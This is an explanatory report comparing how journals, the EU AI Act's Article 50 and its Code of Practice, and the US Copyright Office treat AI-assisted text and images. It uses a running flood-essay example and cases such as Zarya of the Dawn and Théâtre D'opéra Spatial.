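Many policies exempt some language correction, but they differ on which corrections qualify. Suppose the flood writer submits her essay as an article and her draft contains this sentence: "The water rised 2.4 metre in six hour, and most of resident was not warned before it reach the street." An AI tool could return any of three versions.

- **Corrected:** "The water rose 2.4 metres in six hours, and most of the residents were not warned before it reached the street."
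- **Smoothed:** "Within six hours the water had risen 2.4 metres, reaching the street before most residents received any warning."
- **Rewritten:** "Because the authorities failed to warn residents, a 2.4-metre rise in six hours caught most of the town by surprise."

The corrected version changes only grammar. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from disclosure, and the JAMA Network exempts grammar and spelling checks. The ICMJE accepts such correction but doesn't clearly exempt it, because the passage that accepts it also asks authors to disclose "if and how" they used AI.

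The policies diverge on the smoothed version, which makes the same claims in a different order and with a different construction. *Science* exempts refinement that improves clarity, so its authors need not disclose it. Elsevier requires disclosure once a tool makes "substantive changes to sentence structure", which probably covers it. Under the JAMA Network's policy, it appears to count as manuscript preparation, which authors must disclose. The AMA's style manual has long offered a model for doing so. AMA Style Insider's *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?* reproduces a sample acknowledgment from authors who used ChatGPT to improve the fluency of their English.

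An earlier version of Springer's rules, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, said that AI-assisted copy editing "does not need to be declared". According to Enago's *Springer AI Guidelines*, this exemption covered changes to readability, style, tone and wording, and excluded only generative editorial work and autonomous content creation. In September, Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the publisher had introduced a new framework. Under Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, authors should now declare AI-assisted copy editing as well. *Science* has moved the other way since 2023, from requiring authors to report AI-written text with the full prompt to exempting language polishing.

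The new framework sorts uses by risk into green, amber and red. Polishing language is green and "extensive copy editing" is amber, but the publisher doesn't define "extensive". Disclosure sounds optional for green uses, because the publisher says only that it enhances trust. But in the FAQ on the same page, the publisher tells authors to declare copy editing, so a cautious author would declare it.

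The rewritten version adds the claim that the authorities were to blame for the missing warning, and it changes a street to most of a town. This goes beyond copy editing under any of the definitions above. Springer Nature would probably class it as amber, because the tool has introduced new intellectual content that the author must verify. The added claim is false if the authorities did send a warning and the phone network failed.

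| Policy | Corrected | Smoothed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Report, on a literal reading | Report | Report |
| COPE | No exemption stated | Report | Report |
| Elsevier | Exempt | Probably report | Report |
| Springer Nature, earlier rule | Exempt | Exempt | Report |
| Springer Nature, 2026 | Report | Report | Report |
| *Science*, current guidelines | Exempt | Exempt | Probably report |
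| JAMA Network, August 2026 | Exempt | Probably report | Report |

The author can classify the three versions because she has her draft. An editor who sees only the rewritten sentence cannot know whether the accusation came from her or from the chatbot. The exemption is mostly guidance for honest authors, because editors can rarely enforce it from the text alone. Authors have good reason to keep tracked changes, which would settle many cases.

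Exemptions of this kind depend on the type of edit and don't limit the number of edits. At *Science*, an author could have AI smooth all 300 sentences of a paper without declaring it, but should declare even one sentence that AI drafted. This is defensible if the aim is to keep people accountable for claims, since smoothing should not change them. It is less useful to readers who want to know who wrote the prose.

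### Images and data

Journals are stricter about images than about text because an image in a scientific paper is often the evidence itself. If AI fills in part of a microscope image, that part is invented data. Elsevier bars authors from using AI to create or alter primary research images such as tissue samples, X-rays and patient photographs. Authors may adjust brightness and contrast only with established image software, not AI. The JAMA Network prohibits AI-made or AI-manipulated clinical images outside formally disclosed research methods. It accepts uniform brightness and contrast adjustments if authors disclose the software and keep the originals, according to RheumNow.

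Graphs fall between evidence and illustration. Elsevier lets authors make graphs with AI if they come directly from the data by a method others can reproduce. *Science* allows authors to edit data graphics with AI if they declare it.

The publishers disagree more about diagrams. Elsevier permits AI help with flow charts and timelines if the caption reports it. Springer Nature generally refuses generative images, citing copyright law and publication ethics, but its policy doesn't cover tables, flow charts or simple graphs. *Science* does not allow AI to generate or refine an illustrative diagram unless the editor agrees. The danger of invented evidence can't explain the stricter rule, because a flow chart of how a flood warning reaches a household contains no measurements that AI could fake. In 2023 the *Science* journals linked their position on AI images to developments in copyright law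 and industry standards, Times Higher Education reported.

| Policy | AI help with writing goes in | AI use in research goes in | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Cover letter and paper | Cover letter and paper | Authors disclose them |
| COPE | Methods or similar | Methods or similar | Authors disclose them |
| Elsevier | Declaration before the references | Methods | Diagrams allowed, primary research images barred |
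| Springer Nature | AI Use Declaration at the end | Methods, with a pointer in the declaration | Generally barred |
| *Science* | Acknowledgments | Methods | Barred without the editor's permission |
| JAMA Network | Acknowledgments | Methods | Clinical images barred outside research methods |
| arXiv | The paper, if the use is significant | The paper, if the use is significant | AI policy covers language tools |

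### Rules for peer reviewers

Peer reviewers, the researchers who assess a paper before publication, work under different rules from authors because pasting a manuscript into a chatbot can expose someone else's unpublished results. The ICMJE therefore tells reviewers and editors not to upload manuscripts to any system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree.

This threshold depends on where the reviewer sends the manuscript, not on how much the AI writes. A reviewer who uploads a paper to an online AI tool to check one definition breaks the rule even if she writes her whole report herself. She could avoid this problem by running a model on her own computer, but journals also object to reviewers handing their judgement over to AI. Springer Nature puts delegating peer review to an LLM in its red category, however secure the system.

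Publishers differ on how reviewers may use AI. Springer Nature accepts secure or institutionally approved tools and in some cases lets reviewers enter limited parts of a manuscript. Elsevier forbids uploading any part of a manuscript, even to a private tool, but lets reviewers use an AI tool to improve the language of a report if they say so in the report. The *Science* journals barred reviewers from using AI at all when they began allowing authors to use it in 2023. BJPS tells referees never to use AI in formulating a report.

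The JAMA Network also bars authors from using AI to write their replies to reviewers and editors. A researcher who writes poor English could use AI to help with her paper if she declared it, but would have to answer criticism of the paper without AI.

Confidentiality also limits how journals can enforce their rules on authors. BJPS bars referees and editors from putting manuscripts into Pangram, an AI detector, and Springer Nature warns that some detectors keep uploaded text and train on it. A reviewer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a paper may therefore not be allowed to check it with a detector.

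### The flood essay as a journal article

The flood essay could probably appear in most of these journals if the writer added a short declaration and removed two of its pictures. At an Elsevier journal, she doesn't have to report the spelling checker, but she does have to report the chatbot's paragraph and the translation, which would take about three sentences. Someone who knows both languages and the subject should check the translated text.

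The painted-over cover would cause more trouble. Elsevier may accept AI cover art for a journal, but only if the editor and publisher agree beforehand. Inside an article, *Science* and Springer Nature would generally refuse the picture, and the writer's painting would not clearly change that, because neither exempts painted-over images. She should also send the original photograph of the street. If the article uses the edited version as evidence of the flood, the generated patch alters a primary record, even though the passer-by is irrelevant to the height of the water.

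The JAMA Network might also reject the text, depending on the type of article. It no longer lets authors use AI to draft opinion pieces, letters or online comments, after editors noticed a surge in these submissions, often from people without expertise in the topic. If the flood essay is an opinion piece, the chatbot's paragraph is at best doubtful, because the writer drafted it but the chatbot supplied the final wording. A research article could include the same paragraph with an acknowledgment.

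She could avoid the question by restoring her own paragraph. But the ICMJE asks whether authors used AI "in the production of submitted work", so she should arguably still mention the discarded version in her cover letter. This would add only a sentence to the letter, whereas the same admission would disqualify her from a children's book award under SCBWI's declaration.

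## European Union labelling: standard editing, deepfakes and human review

Journals depend on authors to report their own AI use. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires the company that supplies the AI tool to mark its output, so a picture can be identified as AI-generated even if the person who made it doesn't disclose this.

The article has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four duties. Two concern finished works. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI images, video, audio and text, and deployers must label deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest. The other two require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by bodily features.

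Most of the detail comes from the guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), whose text the Commission approved on 20 July. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers them in English and 22 other languages. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, so it may reject some of the Commission's readings.

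### Marks from providers and labels from deployers

A provider must mark the output and give people a way to detect the mark, so a hidden mark that nobody outside the company can read does not satisfy the Act. The duty applies even if the system is free, and it also binds providers outside the EU that offer their systems there.

Several kinds of output need no mark. The European Commission excludes source code, including comments that form part of it, so the ten lines a chatbot helped write for *Big Walk* would not need one. It also excludes single words, image captions and other very short outputs. In film, animation and game production, material used only within the workflow needs no mark, but the final output does. A studio that generated temporary posters and replaced them before release would probably have nothing to mark, but the Indie Game Awards would disqualify its game.

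People must be able to see or hear the deployer's label without special software, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The label must be present by the time people are first exposed to the content. If a newspaper's staff use AI, the deployer is the newspaper, not the individual journalists. A company that hires an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency is not a deployer. A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer either, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

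### Standard editing and substantial alteration

Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, which the European Commission defines as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. Small corrections to grammar, readability, quality and format qualify. An edit no longer qualifies if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". A separate exception covers systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the case, including the medium, format and style.

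The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling, minor stylistic polishing | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye or dust spots | Removing a person or object, if this changes the picture's meaning and substance |
| Blurring faces | Replacing a face |
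| Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour | Changing a person's skin colour or body shape |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new picture format | Combining images in a way that changes how people or events appear |
| Transcribing a conversation | Imitating a particular person's voice realistically |

Some of the exempt examples do not fit the definition of standard editing. A translation consists entirely of new sentences, and software that colours an old photograph has to infer colours the photograph does not record. The Commission lists the examples for both exceptions together, without saying which exception covers each one. Translation fits the second exception better, because an accurate translation keeps the meaning of the user's input.

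A summary can be accurate and still change what readers learn. For example, an AI summary of a flood report might omit that the sirens failed. This may be why the Commission requires a mark for summaries but not for translations, although a bad translation could mislead readers just as much.

The test is least clear for changes of style. Of the three edited versions of the journal author's sentence about the rising water, the corrected one needs no mark, and the rewritten one, which blames the authorities, clearly does. The smoothed one is harder to classify because it keeps the facts but changes the construction. The Commission's definition refers to "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style alone could be enough to require a mark. But its example of rewriting mentions changes to "style, structure and meaning", which suggests that all three must change. A provider could defend either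 reading, and a system that polishes prose would often produce text that needs a mark under one reading but not the other.

The provider also has to build the marking function before it knows how people will use the system. A phone's eraser tool can detect that it is removing a person, but not whether that person matters to the story. Any editing software that mixes exempt and covered functions has this problem.

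### The four criteria for a deepfake

The label for images, audio and video depends on whether the content is a deepfake. The European Commission splits the Act's definition into four criteria, all of which must apply: the content resembles something; that thing is "existing"; it is a person, object, place, entity or event; and the content falsely appears authentic or truthful.

Resemblance requires a high level of similarity but not an identical copy. The third criterion excludes little, because "entities" includes animals and "events" includes any realistic scene.

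The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a realistic picture of an invented woman outside an invented house can be a deepfake. Dragons and elephants driving cars do not count as "existing". The broad reading suits the purpose of the rule, since a fake photograph of a flood victim can deceive donors whether or not the victim is a real person. But it stretches the word, because if "existing" means "realistic", the criterion adds little to the requirement that the content look authentic. A company facing a fine could reasonably argue that the legislators meant something narrower.

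Most disputes will probably be about whether content falsely appears authentic. A picture can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but photorealism alone doesn't make it one. The audience's expectations also matter. Film-goers expect special effects, so a scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city is not a deepfake, but a digital replica of a dead actor probably is. An advertisement may show a real car against a generated landscape without a label, as long as it does not mislead buyers about the car. If AI makes the product look better than it is, the picture needs a label.

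Under the Commission's approach, content that would not mislead the average viewer may still count as deceptive if it would mislead children, elderly people or people who know little about AI, and the deployer can foresee that they will see it. This lowers the threshold for anything on the open internet, where almost every audience includes some of these people. Deployers do not have to plan for every possible repost, and a company that shows a video only in its staff newsletter need only consider whether it would mislead its staff.

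Small changes to real recordings may not create a deepfake. The Commission's examples include noise reduction, colour correction and removing a passer-by from the background. The Commission is stricter about journalism, where substantial AI editing of the background can affect whether readers should trust the picture.

The label applies only to fakes made with AI. Someone who removes a witness from a photograph by hand deceives readers in the same way but does not have to label the image under Article 50. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap. It lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video, however they were made, among the measures that the largest platforms and search engines may take against systemic risks.

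### Lighter labels for art

Deepfakes in films, satire and other evidently artistic, creative or fictional works still have to be disclosed, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission's examples of such works include a film with a digitally de-aged actor and a manipulated picture of a politician that clearly mocks a policy. The film could therefore carry a less intrusive notice than a news report would need.

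The lighter regime applies only if the audience can recognise that the work is art or satire. The Commission reads this condition strictly and excludes ambiguous cases, such as realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on public social media, or a video in the style of a shopping channel in which simulated customers demonstrate a product. A work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative and needs the ordinary label. A documentary-maker who uses AI to recreate a meeting that nobody filmed may therefore not qualify for the lighter regime, even if she considers the scene the most creative part of the film.

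### Public-interest text and the human-review exception

Deployers have to label AI text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission counts politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that people might debate as matters of public interest. The rule covers an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

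Even covered text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, at a minimum by checking the facts. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

Superficial human review, such as correcting only the spelling, does not count. Neither does a check by another AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies to the article.

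The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. Suppose an editor checks and approves a report on a contaminated well, and the website's AI system then shortens it and drops the sentence telling residents to boil their water. The article then needs a label or a new review.

The exception depends on what happened after the AI wrote the text, regardless of how much the AI wrote. A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by a chatbot without labelling it, as long as an editor checks the facts and the publisher takes responsibility. Readers may therefore never learn that a machine wrote it. Journals also want someone to answer for every claim, but they ask authors to disclose the AI as well.

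The exemption for human-reviewed text has a reasonable defence. The Act aims to reduce deception, and a false statement about a well, for example, is dangerous whoever wrote it. A fact-check can catch the error, while a label would leave the reader to find it. Without the exemption, newspapers might also label everything as a precaution, and readers could stop noticing the labels. But outsiders can't see whether a review took place or how careful it was.

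The human review exception does not cover images, audio or video, so an editor who checks a deepfake and takes responsibility for it must still label it.

### How the Code of Practice lost its classification

Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. Independent experts led the drafting, which went through three versions. The first, dated 17 December 2025, addressed both providers and deployers, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025).

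That draft would have required deployers to classify deepfakes and published text as either "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". A second draft appeared in March 2026, and the European Commission (2026) gave participants until 30 March to comment on it. Another law firm, Freshfields, compared the first draft with the final code in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) and found that the drafters had removed the classification.

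The wording of the Act probably made it hard to defend classifying content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". Article 50 requires deployers to disclose that content is "artificially generated or manipulated", and the duty is the same for generated and manipulated content. The classification would have required deployers to make a distinction that the law does not. It would also have been difficult to apply when, for example, a journalist writes an outline, a chatbot turns it into an article and the journalist then rewrites half of it. "Fully AI-generated" is wrong for such an article, and "AI-assisted" seems too weak.

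The argument for classification is that people may care whether content is wholly generated or only altered. A video of a speech that never took place and a real video with one altered face are both deepfakes, but viewers cannot tell from a plain "AI" label which one they are watching.

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires a label built around the letters "AI". It encourages but does not require deployers to say whether AI generated or modified the content and to name the change, for instance that AI altered a face. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the beginning or, if its meaning has been explained enough to the public, a recognisable sound.

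The code comes with three free icons. Freshfields describes them as one for fully generated content, one for modified content and a basic one for either. User tests favoured versions with an explicit word such as "modified". A deployer who can't decide between the categories can use the basic icon, and many probably will for mixed work.

The human rights organisation WITNESS, in *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), objected that the second draft made the whole record of a file's history optional. It proposed separating information about the system, such as which tools and models someone used and in what order, from information that could identify a person. The code would require the first kind and protect the second by default.

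This would have avoided much of the trouble with two categories, because software can record "removed an object" without anyone deciding whether the picture is "AI-assisted". In the final code, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to store the type of operation but do not require it. The Commission's guidelines do not require a full history either.

The final code requires less paperwork for the human-review exception than the first draft did. Deployers must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organise reviews, but Freshfields notes that they need not record each review. This saves newsrooms work, but an authority investigating a misleading article may find only a description of how the newsroom normally works.

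### Watermarks and the 200-token cut-off

For images, audio, video and text in formatted files, Bontcheva and colleagues ask providers for at least two kinds of hidden mark. One is digitally signed metadata, which is attached to the file and records that AI generated or manipulated the content. The other is a watermark, an imperceptible pattern in the pixels, sounds or words. Taking a screenshot can remove the metadata, but a good watermark should survive screenshots, printing and scanning.

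Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer copied into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it relies on the watermark alone. The code requires a watermark only for text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words).

Watermark detection produces fewer false positives in longer passages. One common watermarking method secretly divides the possible next tokens into two halves and makes the generator favour one half. Suppose ordinary writing takes 50% of its tokens from the favoured half and watermarked writing takes 60%. In a passage of 50 tokens, the average would be 25 for ordinary writing and 30 for watermarked writing. Ordinary writing would reach 30 by chance about one time in ten, so a detector using that threshold would wrongly flag many writers. In a passage of 200 tokens, the averages would be 100 and 120, and ordinary writing would reach 120 by chance only about once in 350 passages.

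A stronger preference for certain words would make short passages easier to detect, but the generator would more often produce less suitable ones. In its December 2025 draft, the European Commission (2025) asked for advice on very short texts because marking them would reduce their quality. Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 tokens because current techniques reach a basic level of reliability at that length, and they expect the figure to fall as the techniques improve.

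The cut-off makes the watermark easy to avoid. A writer who asks for a 1,500-word article in one request gets watermarked text, but if she asks for twelve short paragraphs separately, the code requires no watermark in any of them. She might do this innocently, since many people revise their work paragraph by paragraph.

Longer text is also hard for the public to check. Providers must generally offer free detection tools, but they may restrict the tool for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because its results can mislead. If an editor has reviewed an AI-written newspaper article, an ordinary reader might therefore see no label and have no access to a tool that detects the watermark.

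### Dates, fines and enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text, and providers of new generative systems have had to mark their output. Providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Providers that signed the code must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until they do, someone who finds a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another.

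Pictures, audio and video made before 2 August do not need to be labelled or marked retroactively. For text, the date of publication matters. According to the European Commission, an article that a chatbot wrote in July but a website published in September needs a label, unless an exception applies.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined up to €30,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated.

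*EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported on 3 August that the rules were enforceable across the EU. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. Anyone can complain to an authority, and authorities can also act without a complaint. Older systems came under the marking duty only on 2 December, so authorities have had very little time to test the duty on the generators most people were already using.

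About 190 companies and organisations had signed the voluntary code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can expect authorities to focus on whether they follow the code, and may receive a lower fine if they have tried to follow it. Companies that don't sign must prove that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

### The flood essay under Article 50

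Suppose the flood writer publishes her essay professionally on a news website. A flood concerns public safety and the environment, so the essay is clearly about a matter of public interest. The table separates the duties of the companies behind her tools from those of the publisher, or of the writer if she publishes it herself.

| Use of AI | Hidden mark from the provider | Label for readers |
|---|---|---|
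| Spelling check | No | No |
| Rewritten paragraph | Probably, but no watermark under the code if it is shorter than 200 tokens | Only without human review and editorial responsibility |
| Translation | No | Only without human review and editorial responsibility |
| Painted-over cover | Yes, on the generated picture | If it could pass for a real photograph |
| Erased passer-by | If the removal changes the picture's meaning and substance | If it makes the scene falsely appear authentic or truthful |

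The rewritten paragraph needs no label if an editor checks its facts and the website takes editorial responsibility for it. If she publishes the essay herself, she may be able to do both. The Commission allows an individual to hold editorial responsibility and does not say the reviewer must be someone other than the writer. She would still have to check the paragraph properly, including any claim the chatbot added about who failed to warn the town.

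The translation is exempt from marking but may still need a label. The Commission gives a reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label, which implies that an unreviewed one does. If the editor approves the original and an AI system then translates it, nobody has reviewed the version foreign readers see. Someone who can read both versions has to check the translation before the website publishes it without a label.

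The provider has to mark the cover picture when its system generates it, before the writer starts painting over it. The watermark may survive in the parts she leaves uncovered, so a detector could still find AI in a picture that is mostly her own work. If the finished picture could pass for a photograph, it probably needs the ordinary label rather than the lighter one for art, because it illustrates a piece of reporting.

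The Commission's examples of minor changes include an edit almost identical to removing the passer-by. Even on a news website, the photograph probably needs a label only if the passer-by's absence supports a false claim, such as that the police had cleared the street. An editor's approval would not exempt the photograph from that requirement, although it could exempt the entire essay from labelling.

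## US copyright: registration decisions and court rulings on human control

In the EU, a newspaper can leave an AI-written article unlabelled if an editor checks it and the paper takes responsibility for it. In the United States, the same check would not give the newspaper copyright in the article, because a person has to create the wording, not just approve it.

Copyright arises automatically, without registration, once someone records an original work in a lasting form. Registration allows owners to enforce their rights in court, and the certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, and its examiners have considered far more works containing AI material than judges have.

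### Protection for parts of a work

Courts find the human authorship requirement in the text of the Copyright Act, because several of its provisions make sense only if an author is a person. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and applicants must give the author's nationality or domicile. One court refused to protect a wildflower garden because it owed its form to nature. Another refused to protect text supposedly written by spiritual beings, but accepted copyright in the compilation of the messages into a book.

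Copyright often covers only part of a work. In *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that it protects only the parts that are original to the author. Originality requires very little creativity, but hard work alone is not enough. A publisher who adds an introduction and pictures to a nineteenth-century novel can claim copyright in the additions, but anyone can still copy the novel. The U.S. Copyright Office treats AI material similarly. A film with AI-generated backgrounds is copyrightable as a whole, even if the backgrounds are not.

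Copyright law therefore sets no percentage of AI material at which a work loses all protection. If AI generated every picture in a comic, the script can still be protected. An SCBWI award would exclude that comic even if only one panel were generated.

### What applicants must disclose

Under its guidance of 16 March 2023, the Office requires applicants to disclose AI material that is more than de minimis and asks them to state briefly what the human author contributed. These duties extend an old practice: in 1909, applicants were already asked to identify the "new matter" in a work on application forms. Someone who registers a song with a sample from an earlier recording must likewise exclude the sample.

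The statement can be very short. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief, gives "new artwork" and "some preexisting material" as adequate descriptions. Applicants do not have to list their tools or calculate how much of the work each one produced. This keeps the form simple, but later readers of the registration may not learn how much of the work came from a machine.

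The Office gives facts, ideas and direct quotes as examples of material that applicants need not exclude. These examples don't help much in deciding whether an applicant must exclude an AI-generated patch in a photograph. The Office expects that some future cases may be close.

Applicants do not have to report AI output that they consulted but left out of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office discusses songwriters who use AI to brainstorm and writers who use it to draft an outline. If they refer to the output without incorporating it, the copyright in their own work should be unaffected. A contest that bans AI use at any stage would exclude the same song or book.

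An owner can lose a copyright registration over a false statement in the application. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. The case wasn't about AI, but the same disclaimer rule covers AI material. An owner who loses a registration this way keeps the copyright in her own contribution but can no longer rely on that certificate in court.

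Examiners depend heavily on what applicants tell them. Jason Allen's 2022 application for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* did not mention AI. The Office learned that he had used it only because the picture had attracted national media attention, so a less famous picture might well have been registered.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The Office also discovered undisclosed AI use in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova wrote the text and used the image generator Midjourney to make the images, with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office had already registered the comic, so it began proceedings to cancel the registration.

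On 21 February 2023, the US Copyright Office replaced Kashtanova's registration with a narrower one. It covered the text, the selection of the images, and the arrangement of images and text on each page, but not the individual images. Another publisher could not reproduce Kashtanova's pages, but this copyright would not stop it from using a picture of the heroine on its own.

The Office also accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual images could count as human authorship. Copyright could then protect the edits to an image but not the underlying image itself.

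The ruling helps people who combine many generated images more than those who use one or two. The U.S. Copyright Office generally considers a selection of only two or three elements too small to protect as a compilation. A children's author could probably claim copyright in her arrangement of thirty generated illustrations, but a novelist with one generated cover could not claim much for placing it in front of her text.

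### A drawing and a photograph as starting points

People can also give an AI system their own drawing or photograph to work from. The Copyright Office has treated the results differently in two decisions.

For *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing out of it and gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman". The system produced a three-dimensional face that kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed what the system had added, including the realistic lips and rosebuds and the lighting in the background. The Copyright Office registered the work in March 2023, but only for human drawing that was "clearly perceptible" and separable from the AI-generated material.

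This limit is difficult to apply to an actual picture. Kashtanova designed the outline of the mask, but the machine produced the shading inside it and every pixel of the final line. Tracing the outline would be copying Kashtanova, but borrowing only the lighting would not. A court would have trouble judging a copy that took some of the outline and some of the lighting.

Ankit Sahni used an AI painting app called RAGHAV to turn a photograph into *SURYAST*, a picture in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. After the Copyright Office refused to register it, he asked the Office twice to reconsider. Skadden's *Copyright Office Rejects Application for AI-Generated Work Based on a Photograph* (2023) lists the creative decisions he relied on: choosing the photograph, choosing the Van Gogh painting and setting how strongly the app should apply its style. According to ArentFox Schiff's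 *Copyright Office Review Board Denies AI-Human Authorship Claim for Third Time*, he also argued that his decisions explained the sunset, the clouds, the contours of a building and a sky that filled the upper two thirds of the picture.

The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board, which decides final appeals within the Office, upheld the refusal on 11 December 2023 because Sahni had too little control over what the app generated (*Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST*). In its 2025 report, the Office added that the output did not clearly show his photograph, whereas Kashtanova's drawing was easy to see in *Rose Enigma*.

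That distinction is not entirely convincing, because part of Sahni's composition survived if the building and the sky stayed where he had photographed them. The Office gave a better reason in an earlier refusal, which, according to Skadden, treated *SURYAST* as a derivative work, meaning a new version of an existing one. Copyright in a new version covers only what its author adds, and here the app had added the brushstrokes. Sahni could still have copyright in the photograph.

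The Office could have used the same reasoning to refuse *Rose Enigma*, because the machine also made all the changes to Kashtanova's drawing. Instead, its 2025 report accepts that people own any part of their own work that remains perceptible in an AI output. An applicant in Sahni's position today would do best to disclaim the style and claim only the parts of the photograph that viewers can still recognise.

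### *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*

Allen's picture won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register it that September, naming himself as the only author.

Allen told the examiner that he had entered text prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four images each time. He chose one, generated variations similar in style and composition, and eventually accepted a result. He then removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with two upscaling tools, including the AI program Gigapixel.

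The examiner thought that Allen had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to those additions. Allen declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Review Board issued its final refusal on 5 September 2023, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Algorithmic Artistry*.

The case therefore does not prove that AI art cannot be registered. Allen's prompts did not make him the author of the Midjourney image, but his application failed because he would not disclaim that image. The U.S. Copyright Office told the court that a limited claim would probably have succeeded. It also wrote that it had registered thousands of works made with AI, but it cited its own report from a year earlier, which mentions only hundreds.

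A limited registration would have been worth much less to Allen because the figures, poses, composition and lighting in the final picture were nearly identical to those in the Midjourney image. He could have claimed his Photoshop changes, but would have had little power to stop someone from selling posters of a version without them.

### Why prompts are not enough

The Office's 2025 report starts from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. "An opera on another planet" is an idea that different painters would express differently. In the Office's view, a prompt supplies ideas and the system determines how they are expressed.

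It relies on cases about people who gave instructions to others. A woman who told programmers what a piece of software should do was not its author, because she described the program without writing any of it. But a man who had a printing firm prepare a composite of several maps could be its author, because he had specified the work so closely that the printers needed only to transcribe it. A person can therefore be the author of a work that someone else produces, provided the other party's contribution is "rote or mechanical".

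To show that AI systems do much more than transcribe, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in foggy weather. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colour and pose, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the prompt again produced a very different cat.

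This is a useful illustration but a weak test, because the Office tried one prompt, made up partly of stock phrases such as "cinematic lighting", and did not try to refine it. Nobody disputes that such a prompt leaves details unspecified. A more informative test would be to have a skilled user plan a picture in advance and see how much of the plan appears in the result. Even then, the Office could reply that the machine had supplied every detail the plan left out.

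Several people told the Office that repeated prompting gives users control. One publishers' group compared it to a painter adding dabs of paint until the canvas looks right, but the Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. The Office agreed with the Guild and wrote that users who revise a prompt are "re-rolling" the dice. In its view, the final image shows only that the user accepted the system's interpretation.

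Comparing Allen to a painter works only if his earlier choices carry over into later images. Paint stays on the canvas while the painter decides what to add, but a new prompt can replace the whole picture. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true of the prompts, but when he chose an image for the variations feature, his choice did influence the composition of the next four images. This gave him a little control over the result, though much less than a painter has.

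The Office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that people become authors by choosing an output and accepting it as their own. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the example of someone who goes into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one. That person had the idea and chose the painting, but isn't its author because someone else painted it.

In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, an American court suggested that artists could adopt their own accidents. It gave the example of a copyist whose hand jerks at a clap of thunder and who decides to keep the new line. But the copyist's own hand made that line, so the example is little help to someone who adopts a picture that a machine made.

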